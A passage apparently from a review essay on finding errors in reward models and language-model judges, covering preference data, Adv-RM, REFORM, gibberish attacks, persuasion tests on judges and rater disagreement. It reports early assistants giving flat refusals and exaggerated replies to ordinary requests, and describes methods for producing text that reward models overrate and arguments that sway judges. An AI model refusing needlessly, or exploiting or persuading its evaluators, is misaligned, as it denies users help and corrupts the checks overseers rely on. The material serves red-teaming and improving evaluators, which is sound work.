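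A refusal usually loses in the first set and wins in the second, so a preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues therefore trained preference models on both sets together, and large models learned both without much difficulty. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reported that chatbots trained on both sets were significantly more harmless than those trained on helpfulness alone.

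Early on, Anthropic's assistant began to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. A user who expressed slight displeasure might be advised to see a therapist. Bai and colleagues trace this to having workers pick the more harmful of two replies. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, so the next pair usually starts from a worse position. After a few turns, the data contains many comparisons between bad and very bad replies and few examples of an excellent one. The preference model therefore learns mainly to penalize harmful content, and it gives high scores to flat refusals because they contain none.

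Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, like a "hostage negotiator". The model had little chance to learn this because the replies it learned from almost never did it. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others have workers choose the better reply. But in early trials, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply.

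Sparrow's design avoids some of this. Participants judged whether a reply broke a rule, regardless of the alternatives, and other people chose the best replies in a separate task.

### Errors in the reward model that nobody sees

Suppose a participant tries to make a chatbot mock their accent, and it politely declines. The participant records that it followed the rule, and the rule model agrees. The rule model might also have wrongly passed a sarcastic compliment about the accent, but the chatbot didn't write one, so no rater could catch the error. Someone attacking the rule model directly could have written the compliment and checked how the model scored it.

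An error like this can stay harmless until reinforcement learning makes the chatbot give such replies more often, or until developers use the same reward model to train another chatbot that is more often sarcastic.

Indirect attack also produces fewer violations as the chatbot improves. At Sparrow's final rate, 1,000 attacks would produce about 80, and the reward model may already recognise most of them. The other conversations, which the chatbot handled well, are still useful because a classifier also needs acceptable examples, especially ones that look suspicious. But they contain few chances to catch the reward model approving a bad response.

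Selecting replies by score hides errors in a different way. With rejection sampling, workers saw only the two highest-scoring replies out of 16. They had a good chance of seeing a harmful reply that the preference model overrated, but a good reply that it underrated was among the 14 that nobody read. Workers could therefore miss that the model was wrongly giving low scores to frank but harmless answers, which would make the chatbot seem evasive. The researchers did see evasiveness, but they didn't examine the rejected replies to find out whether this was the cause.

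Bai and colleagues did find some errors by testing their preference models on comparisons written by people rather than by a chatbot. The models chose correctly 86% of the time, but were confidently wrong about a few comparisons. The worst case is a question about how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the writer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other reply is a fluent explanation that gets details such as the number of electors wrong. The model strongly preferred the second. Bai and colleagues think this may be because the model was trained only on replies from language models, and they conclude that it would not be robust to deliberate attack.

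It's less clear that the model mispredicted human judgement. Anthropic's researchers had decided which reply was better. The crowdworkers whose choices the model had learned from did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with broken web links, so they might have picked the wrong explanation too. If so, the model correctly predicted a mistake the crowdworkers would have made.

In another test, which used no new text, they split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a chatbot to score well on one of the models. The two models' scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the chatbot had begun to exploit mistakes specific to that model. But both halves came from the same workers and chatbots, so the two models may share errors, as Bai and colleagues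 acknowledge. If neither half contained sarcastic insults, for example, both models could overrate them and their scores would still agree.

The most practical remedy is to keep collecting replies from a chatbot trained on the latest reward model, because the chatbot tends to produce whatever that model overrates. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for five weeks, retraining both models each time. To check that the benefit didn't come just from extra data, they trained two chatbots on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the earliest data and the other using an even mixture of early and later data. Workers clearly preferred the second.

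But the weekly rounds covered only helpfulness, adding 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no attacks. Of the 44,000 attack comparisons in the dataset, 42,000 came from the first chatbot, before any preference model had influenced its replies. Ganguli and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 attacks on chatbots that had been trained with a preference model or used one to select their replies, but they used these attacks only to evaluate the chatbots. They trained the preference model on attacks against the prompted chatbot. DeepMind came closer to a full cycle of attacks and retraining, because participants attacked successive versions of Sparrow and their ratings were used to retrain the rule model.

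## Current reward models and language-model judges: people and machine search

A reward model has to score answers on almost any subject, and people can't write enough test cases by hand to cover that range. Much of the search for errors in 2025 and 2026 was therefore automatic. Programs retrieved or wrote thousands of candidate texts, and people checked some or none of them.

A program that searches for errors without raters has to guess their judgements. If a guess is wrong, the "error" the program finds may be a correct prediction by the model.

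### People and algorithms against the same classifier

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compared how well people and programs could mislead a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier got 93.8% of ordinary reviews right. Forty-three crowdworkers each tried to make it mislabel four reviews by replacing single words, without adding or deleting any. A web page showed them the new prediction after each change and highlighted the words that affected it most. They were instructed to preserve the review's meaning and grammar. Four published algorithms also attacked the same reviews by replacing words, and a separate group of crowdworkers rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

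One review complained about famous actors appearing in a very dull film. A participant changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind", and the classifier's label switched from negative to positive. Raters still gave the edited review 1.4 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), so the new label was wrong.

| Attacker | Reviews mislabelled after the attack | Share of those with the original sentiment, according to raters | Average queries to the classifier per valid success |
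|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough success rate for valid errors. TextFooler has the highest rate, at about 92% of reviews, and people have the lowest, at about 28%. The algorithms ran without human input. They mostly replaced words with others of similar meaning, on the assumption that this would preserve the sentiment, and the raters agreed that it did at least 82% of the time. The participants understood the reviews, but the easiest way to change the prediction is to change a review's meaning.

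Mozes and colleagues stress that people needed far fewer queries than machine search. This matters mainly when queries are expensive or the classifier's owner limits them, because a small classifier answers in a fraction of a second. The participants were much slower, taking an average of 111 minutes over their four reviews, partly because they had to try at least 15 changes on each.

Replacing single words is also what the algorithms were built to do. In a practice exercise, participants could write a whole review from scratch, which none of the four algorithms can do, and 80% of their reviews fooled the classifier. Swapping synonyms also would not help much in finding out whether a reward model prefers a wrong explanation of tax law to a correct one. A program has to find or write entirely different answers to test that, and it can no longer assume that the original label still applies.

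### Skywork-Reward-V2: people check what a program retrieves

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check examples rather than search for them. The researchers, at Skywork AI, collected 40 million labelled pairs of responses from public datasets and later discarded about 14 million. Language models had supplied many of the labels.

The work had two stages. The first ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs of responses. Annotators started from an existing set of good-quality pairs and decided for themselves which response was better. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see if it worked. They could consult a language model but not rely on it for the decision.

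In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, then tested it on the pairs that people had labelled. For each human-labelled pair, a program retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data, and it retrieved more of them where the reward model had done badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotators' choice, the number retrieved was

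k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The search retrieved eight similar pairs for a pair with p = 0.3, which the model got wrong, three for a pair with p = 0.69, and one for a pair with p = 0.95. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The new labels went into the training data for the next round.

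The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair could stay as it was. Otherwise, the language models decided. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on only human-checked pairs and used its agreement as a further filter. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

To measure what the annotators contributed, Liu and colleagues had the same people label three comparable batches of data with different amounts of help. They then trained a reward model on each batch:

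| What the annotators had | Average score on reward-model benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes by a language model on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools, under the full instructions | 74.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points from reading alone is negligible, since models trained on the three batches beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 points with tools is much more convincing. A person who only reads two answers about a drug interaction, for example, may pick the more fluent one, and the reward model probably makes the same mistake.

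In another comparison, language models labelling on their own raised the score by 0.1 points, and human labelling raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than letting them label without any. These figures come from the first round only. All the versions labelled the same random sample of pairs, so the comparison shows that careful labelling helps, but it doesn't test whether looking for pairs like the model's errors helps, which was the part of the method closest to an adversarial search.

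More data also helped, but only when it was filtered. In an early version of the project, 12 million unfiltered pairs did not raise the starting model's score, while filtered pairs kept improving it, with the largest gains in the automatic second stage. The finished model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. On the hardest part of a test of whether style skews a reward model's scoring of substance, its accuracy was 86.5%, up from 49.3% for Skywork's previous model of the same size.

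All of this depends on what people and language models have already put into public datasets. The retrieval program can find a pair that resembles a known error, but it can't write a new pair.

### Using another reward model in place of a rater

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to write new responses that are bad but get high scores from a target reward model. In place of a human verdict that a response is bad, the method uses a low score from a second reward model, called the reference model.

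The writer first has to get a response past a threshold, the target's average score for an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same prompt. Above the threshold it earns

attack reward = target score − λ × reference score

and below it, always less. The researchers rescaled both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the reference model earns 21. A response that both models rate highly, at 2 and 1, earns −8.

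λ is large because two reward models can also disagree about a good response, if one scores it as good and the other as superb. Weighting the scores equally in a simulation cut the success rate from 93% to 16%. In the same simulation, where a larger reward model supplied the true verdicts, disagreement indicated low quality for the attack responses, where it was extreme (its correlation with true quality was −0.70), but not for ordinary responses (−0.05).

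The researchers then attacked three reward models that had done well on the RewardBench benchmark. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which response, compared 50 attack pairs per method. Two language-model judges did the same on a larger set. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the annotators or the judge considered worse.

| Reward model under attack | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
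|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The annotators judged that TextFooler succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time against these models. So the reference model was a fairly good substitute for people, at least for finding responses this bad. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation.

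The 24% in the table shows the risk of checking such results with a judge. If Bukharin and colleagues had relied on Llama 405B alone, they would have concluded that most of their attacks on Llama-Nemotron had failed. Part of the gap may come from the stricter rule that a judge had to prefer the same response in both orders. The researchers also suspect that the attacks fool the judges.

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response was marked as better than the attack, retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety. A chatbot trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model, though its best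 performance was only slightly higher. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

The method can't find a bad response that the reference model also overrates. This could be a problem for the two Nemotron models, for example, because both come from Nvidia and one was the reference for attacking the other. A search with people wouldn't have this weakness. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed looking for texts on which a reward model and human annotators disagree, but didn't carry out the search. Bukharin and colleagues mention this proposal, and think that relying on annotators in this way would be expensive and difficult.

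### Guessing the verdict from the chatbot that wrote the text

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose REFORM, a method that needs no reference model. It assumes that a chatbot trained on human preferences writes good responses, and that a chatbot trained on the same data with the labels swapped writes bad ones.

To find good responses that the reward model underrates, the program steers the well-trained chatbot as it writes. At each step, it takes the few words the chatbot would most probably write next, calculates the reward for the text so far with each one added, and favours the word that gives the lowest reward. The response should be sensible, because every word was a likely one, but have an unusually low score. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, the program uses the badly trained chatbot and favours the likely words that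 give the highest reward.

Each new response is a variant of one in the training data, where people had marked one response as better. It counts as an error if

score(new good response) < score(original worse response), or

score(new bad response) > score(original better response)

The assumption behind this can fail, because a good chatbot pushed towards low-scoring words may well produce a bad answer, and then the low score is correct. Limiting the chatbot to likely words reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Pathmanathan and Huang had the language models Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assess whether the responses were still good or bad as intended. By that measure, REFORM found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or prompts based on known preferences, and found overrated bad responses about as well as the alternatives did. Pathmanathan and Huang used the variants without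 human labels because of the cost, and suggest another round of human annotation to improve them.

REFORM also starts from different examples than Skywork's retrieval program. It makes variants of the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model is most confidently right, because earlier work had found that these pairs have a large influence on training. The reported totals of training pairs grew by 10%, or two new pairs for each selected one. Either the reward model misjudged nearly all the variants, or the totals include some that it judged correctly.

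The researchers tested the retrained reward models on responses that a language model had altered by adding padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. On average, these alterations reduced accuracy less than before retraining, although the models did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These drops amount to three and nine more mistakes out of 512 pairs each, which could be chance. Both models were already wrong about roughly a third of unaltered pairs, so sensitivity to odd spelling was probably not their main problem.

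### Gibberish that outscores a good answer

Adv-RM and REFORM both search among texts that a language model would write, which are mostly readable. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. A language model handles text as a sequence of numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word. The researchers let a model write an answer, then changed which word each number stood for before passing the text to the reward model. In one version they looked up the numbers in a different model's vocabulary, and in the other they used a single random shuffle of the vocabulary throughout.

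The reward model scored the scrambled text, and the writer was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize that score. The writer had access only to the scores, not to the reward model's internals. Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The researchers then tested the writer on 100 new prompts, collecting eight responses to each, and counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

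The targets were two of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which Liu and colleagues had built with extensive checking. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

| Response | Llama version: average score | Llama version: success rate | Qwen version: average score | Qwen version: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random words and fragments | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
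| Attack with another model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" many times among fragments of several languages. The reward model gave it a score of 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that only about 1 person in 500,000 would prefer GPT-5's story.

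Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings, but they hardly need them, because nobody would call this a better story. People's judgement is safer to guess here than for any of the other automatic methods.

People who try to write plausible text would never produce such a response, and even people allowed to write nonsense would probably miss it. Random nonsense scores badly, so their first attempts would suggest that the reward model handles it well. Improving an attempt gradually wouldn't help much either. When the researchers cut the responses from the other-vocabulary attack short, the average score stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens (the units that the numbers stand for), then jumped from about 7 to over 30 by 2,048. The program could keep going because it scored 512 responses at every training step, while the participants in the film-review study made about 11 queries per success.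 Redwood's contractors, whose tools suggested replacement words, did drift towards incoherent text, but they still had to keep a recognisable injury in it.

It is less clear how much this matters for training a chatbot. Developers normally penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original way of writing, but Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. They also needed the scrambling step, which no ordinary chatbot has. A filter for unreadable text might catch most of these responses before the reward model scored them. But Adv-RM found that Llama-Nemotron rewarded gibberish in the middle of otherwise readable answers, without any scrambling, which a filter could more easily miss.

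### Judges that change their verdict under pressure

A language-model judge can explain its verdict and respond to objections, so it can fail in ways that a reward model can't. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a preprint from Meta, describes the Wiggle Framework, a test of how often judges change their verdicts when someone disagrees.

The Meta researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was unsafe or whether a person or a machine had written a text. Each judge gave a verdict and then faced up to ten rounds of objections. Some objections expressed mild doubt, while others gave a counterargument, appealed to an expert, or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the hardest version, another language model read the conversation and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

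According to the abstract, verdicts changed 25% to 71% of the time under fixed objections and 62% to 91% of the time against the adaptive persuader. The abstract gives these as ranges across models, but 62% and 91% match the lowest and highest task averages against the persuader, and 71% matches the highest task average under fixed objections. The lowest task average under fixed objections was 2%, for counterarguments on one of the safety tasks. Averaged over tasks and types of pressure, the rates for individual judges ranged from 19% for Grok-4.1 with reasoning to 58% for GPT-5. Elsewhere, the preprint reports that about half of verdicts had changed after ten rounds, so the higher figures for the adaptive persuader may count a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded.

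The new verdicts could be checked against labels for five of the six datasets. Between 56% and 63% of the changed verdicts under fixed or mixed objections moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under adaptive persuasion. The researchers conclude that judges give in to pressure more than they reconsider the evidence.

That is probably right, but the percentages depend on the judges' initial accuracy. If a judge is right about 60 of 100 yes-or-no cases and objections change 30 of its verdicts at random, about 18 of those changes (60%) will be from right to wrong. So a figure around 60% could mean that the objections worked equally well on right and wrong verdicts. If the judge had started with 80 right, the same figure would mean that wrong verdicts were easier to change, although its accuracy would still have fallen.

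The form of the verdict also affected how judges responded to objections. When judges chose between two labels, they tended to change their verdicts at the first objection or not at all, usually towards the stricter label. On a five-point scale, their scores moved gradually and usually became more lenient. The items were the same, so people's opinions of them can't explain the difference.

The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an unselected sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower for fixed and mixed objections, but just as high for the adaptive persuader. The researchers didn't put human raters under the same pressure. Some would surely give in too, particularly on borderline cases, so it is hard to tell how unusual the judges are.

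Most judges give one verdict and never receive an objection. For these, the more relevant result is that verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time, depending on the judge, when the researchers merely repeated the question, added a string of random characters to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments.

The best predictor of whether a verdict would change after an objection was how much the nine judges had disagreed beforehand. The average correlation between their agreement and the rate of change was −0.59, stronger than for a single judge's consistency when asked repeatedly. This may be the most useful finding for anyone with a limited number of human raters. Developers could therefore start by sending people the items on which the judges disagreed. Like uncertainty sampling, though, this would skip any item on which all the judges are confidently wrong.

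### A contest that rewarded disagreement

The contest "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", on the machine-learning competition website Kaggle, had people search for essays that language-model judges would disagree about. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reports that participants submitted short essays, several judges scored each one, and participants did better the more the judges' scores differed.

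This design needs no human labels. If three judges give the same essay 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, at least one must have mispredicted the grade that people would give it. The organisers can therefore score every entry automatically, without the delay that the web-page bounty scheme had at first. Maloyan and Namiot found that the best entries diverted some judges from the grading task altogether, and that some judges were easier to divert than others.

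When judges disagree about an essay, at least one of them is wrong, but the scores don't show which, so a developer who wanted to train on the essays would still need people to grade them. The judge that gave a score of 1 could be the only one that correctly scored a nonsense essay. An essay that every judge overrates by the same amount would earn nothing, so participants had no reason to look for one.

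## Deciding whether a submitted example is an error

When a rater and a judgement model disagree about a text, the rater may be wrong. If the model is usually right, a search for its errors can collect mostly rater errors.

Suppose searchers submit 10,000 texts, each clearly offensive or clearly acceptable, and the model mislabels 100 of them (1%). One rater, who is wrong 5% of the time, also labels all 10,000. The rater disagrees with the model on 95 of the 100 texts it got wrong, but also on 495 of the 9,900 it got right. Only 95 of these 590 disagreements, about 16%, are model errors.

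Now let three raters vote, and assume that each is wrong independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7% of the time, and 58% of its disagreements with the model are real errors. Other voting rules give different results:

| Raters who must disagree with the model | Real errors found, out of 100 | False errors | Share that are real |
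|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two of two | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two of three | 99 | 72 | 58% |
| Three of three | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| Three of five | Nearly 100 | 11 | 90% |

Requiring both of two raters to agree that an example is an error gives cleaner data and costs less than taking a majority of three, but it misses ten real errors instead of one. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses with language models, uses this rule to check a language-model judge. The paper counts an error only if two people both report it without seeing each other's labels or the judge's.

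One person can rate all 10,000 texts, and two more can rate only the 590 on which the first disagreed with the model. If a text counts as an error only when at least one of the two agrees with the first rater, about 95 real errors and 48 false ones remain, so about 66% are real. This takes 11,180 ratings, compared with 30,000 if all three people rated every text.

A good search also helps, because it finds texts that the model is more likely to get wrong. If the model gets 10% of them wrong, 68% of a single rater's disagreements with it are real model errors, as are 94% of a three-person majority's. The model gets a smaller share wrong as it improves, so later rounds need more checking than the first.

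### Raters who make the same mistakes

A slip rate of 5% is too low for some tasks. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated the rate from datasets in which some people had labelled the same item twice. If a person slips with probability p each time, their two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so p can be calculated from how often people contradict themselves. The rate was 5.4% for adult content on web pages and 12.2% for toxic comments. At 12.2%, only 7% of the disagreements from a single rater in the example would be real, and 19% of those from a three-person majority.

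People also slip more on some texts than on others. For comments that between 55% and 60% of raters called toxic, p was 17.6%. This breaks the independence assumption, because a confusing text makes all three raters more likely to be wrong at once. In an extreme case, nobody would slip on 90% of the texts, and everyone would guess at random on the other 10%. The average rate would still be 5%, but a majority of three random guesses is no more accurate than one, so the share of real errors would stay at 16%.

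Raters can also misread an instruction in the same way, or lean towards a verdict they have already seen, as may have happened when annotators corrected Delphi's answers. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, more votes won't correct it.

Language models are a tempting source of extra votes, but their errors overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority of 100 people as the right answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

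k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli gives a figure of 5.79 for human raters on the same dataset, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less.

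In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Such a judge may still reject a correct submission if the model being tested is also a language model, because the two may share the error that the submission exposes.

### How the projects checked submissions

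Facebook's project on offensive messages trusted the searchers' own labels. This requires nothing extra, but it doesn't remove labels that were careless or chosen to win points.

Adversarial NLI and Redwood's timed attacks used two people to check each apparent error and a third to break ties, so each one needed two or three extra labels. This method catches careless labels and false claims, but it works less well on ambiguous texts, because three people choosing between two answers, as in Redwood's test, always produce a majority.

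The hate-speech project had a second annotator check every entry, whether or not it had fooled the model, and an expert settled any objections. Using experts costs more, but it is probably the best way to enforce a detailed definition, because an expert is likely to notice when an annotator has overlooked part of it. The model then learns the expert's standard, which may differ from the public's.

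DeepMind discarded "unsure" ratings of Sparrow's replies. This throws away labels that somebody was paid for, but leaves fewer guesses in the data. It also gives the model less training on borderline cases, and removing those cases from the test set makes the model look more accurate than it is. Redwood counted borderline cases as injurious, which keeps the data but teaches the classifier that some harmless sentences describe injuries.

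For most searches, the best balance of accuracy and effort seems to be having two more people judge each apparent error. They would not see the searcher's label or the model's verdict, and they could answer "unsure". More checking of this kind removes careless mistakes, but raters would still disagree on some examples even if they were all perfectly careful.

### Disagreements that are not mistakes

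Raters sometimes disagree because they hold different views. To separate these cases from slips, Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. If a share s of raters call a comment toxic and each slips with probability p, the share whose primary label is "toxic" is about

(s − p) / (1 − 2p)

Suppose six out of ten raters call a comment toxic. If each rater has a 17.6% chance (p) of giving a label that differs from their settled view, correcting for these slips raises the toxic share to 65%. Slips therefore explain little of the split. If the model labels the comment acceptable, a majority vote counts this as an error, even though about a third of people hold the same settled view.

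The researchers also calculated the best score any model could get when judged against each person's primary label. A model that always predicts the majority verdict has an AUC of 1 (perfect ranking) by the usual method, but 0.73 after the correction. The AUC of a real toxicity classifier also fell to 0.73, from 0.97, but the classifier was still worse than the majority-verdict model, with a corrected precision of 0.51 compared with 0.77. The best possible accuracy was 79.5% for judging adult content on web pages and 99.7% for deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, where people rarely disagree.

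These figures are rough. In a test on comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, the correction closed only about a quarter of the gap between accuracy measured with single labels and accuracy measured with each person's usual label.

A majority vote can also hide a real error. Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up a fifth of the raters. Raters from that group all recognise the insult, but nobody else understands the reference. If the model passes the comment and a searcher from the group submits it as an error, most checkers will agree with the model, and the submission will be rejected as the searcher's mistake. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that the crucial question in hate-speech detection is whether a statement offends the group it targets. They built a model that predicts individual raters' verdicts and used it to estimate how members of the targeted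 group would judge a statement.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured how well a standard toxicity model fits different raters. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's prediction differed from an individual's rating by an average of 0.90 points overall, 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. Training a model to predict each rater separately reduced the errors for these two groups to 0.62 and 0.65. Most of the gain came from information about individuals. With only a rater's demographic groups as information about the rater, the model's average error was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full model.

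With this method, a developer chooses a "jury", such as six women and six men from particular ethnic groups, and the system predicts how its members would vote. The researchers asked moderators of online communities to choose juries for a social media platform. The original raters were 74% White, and the juries had 2.9 times their share of non-White members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. When a classification changes, both predictions may be accurate, each for a different group, so the change doesn't show that either was wrong. Somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, as in the dispute over Delphi.

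Experts and the public can also disagree about whether a conversation is unsafe. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), people in the United States rated the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings. The majority verdict differed from that of trust and safety experts on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%.

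Each conversation received 104 votes, so careless slips probably don't explain most of this gap. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may notice violations that other people don't know about or don't mind. If a model rated as safe the roughly 105 conversations that only the experts considered unsafe, the experts would count all of them as errors and the crowd would count none.

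### Language models on questions that divide people

A developer who wants to avoid counting contested cases as errors could ask a language-model judge which cases are contested. But *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found that these judges often take sides on questions that divide people. The study's questions covered subjects such as moral dilemmas, politics and personal taste. Where human votes were available, most of the questions chosen were ones on which no answer had more than 70% of the votes.

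GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each stayed neutral 94% of the time when they answered political and social questions directly and had a neutral option. When they compared an argument for each side, GPT-4o declared a tie in only 18% of cases and Llama in 0.3%. When they scored each argument separately, the scores tied in 23% of cases for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama.

A judge could choose an argument because it was better written, without agreeing with its answer to the question, since the prompt asked about qualities such as accuracy and depth. The researchers tried replacing the arguments with a bare "yes" and "no", but GPT-4o then gave both very low scores for being unhelpful. The prompt also affected how often GPT-4o was neutral. On a set of questions with conflicting evidence online, it was neutral 85% of the time when the prompt offered an explicit neutral option and 31% of the time when it didn't.

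The five models are now old, and newer evidence is more encouraging. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models with three human annotators on questions about court opinions, and allowed the answer "hard to say". The models were less certain when the annotators agreed less. A model judge that can answer "hard to say" may help to find contested cases, but a confident verdict from a judge without that option is poor evidence that people would agree.

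### Predicting the distribution of verdicts

A model can predict what share of people would give each verdict instead of predicting a single label. Its prediction is then an error if the predicted share differs from the true share by more than chance can explain. Using this definition can reverse a majority vote's decision about whether an example is an error.

A majority vote among raters can be misleading when a model predicts what share of people would find a comment offensive. Suppose the model predicts 60%, and four out of ten raters find the comment offensive. This is weak evidence of an error, even though the majority disagrees with the model, because four or fewer out of ten raters would find the comment offensive about 17% of the time if the true share were 60%. Now suppose the model predicts 95%, and six out of ten raters find the comment offensive. The model has almost certainly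 overestimated the share, even though the majority agrees with it, because a result that low would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the prediction were right.

To measure the size of such errors, Radharapu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over the possible verdicts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If people split 60–40, a model that predicts 50–50 has a divergence of about 0.007, and one that predicts 100–0 has a divergence of about 0.24. A majority vote would count the second prediction as correct. The researchers found that judges comparing two arguments were further from the human distribution than judges scoring them separately.

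The main disadvantage is the number of ratings needed. With 100 raters, a measured share of 60% still has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The conversations in DICES needed 36,400 ratings, which would take about 1,200 hours at the median time of two minutes each. Slips also make people look more divided than they are. If everyone considers a comment toxic but slips 12% of the time, it will look as if 12% of people find it acceptable.

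### Systems that have to act

A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, so if people split 60–40, it can't satisfy both groups. Gordon and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model can predict the distribution of people's judgements perfectly and still lead to decisions that many users oppose. Following the majority leaves the fewest people dissatisfied, and a single label needs far fewer ratings than an estimate of the distribution. The developer may also sometimes want a definite answer despite the disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of alcohol, which is legal in some countries and not in others.

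The majority is a sensible standard only if both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad. Let q be the share of people who find a comment offensive, a the harm to each of them if it stays up, and b the harm to each of the others if the site removes it. Removing it does less harm when

q > b / (a + b)

If leaving an offensive comment up is as harmful as removing an acceptable one, the threshold is 50%, which is the majority rule. If it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%.

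The most important errors are then those that put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, predicting 5% when the true share is 20% leads to the wrong decision, but predicting 60% when it is 95% does not. A developer can therefore train on single labels and still keep every rater's vote. The votes take up almost no storage, and the developer can use them to recheck old examples if the threshold or the choice of raters changes.

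## Whether training on the found errors helps on other inputs

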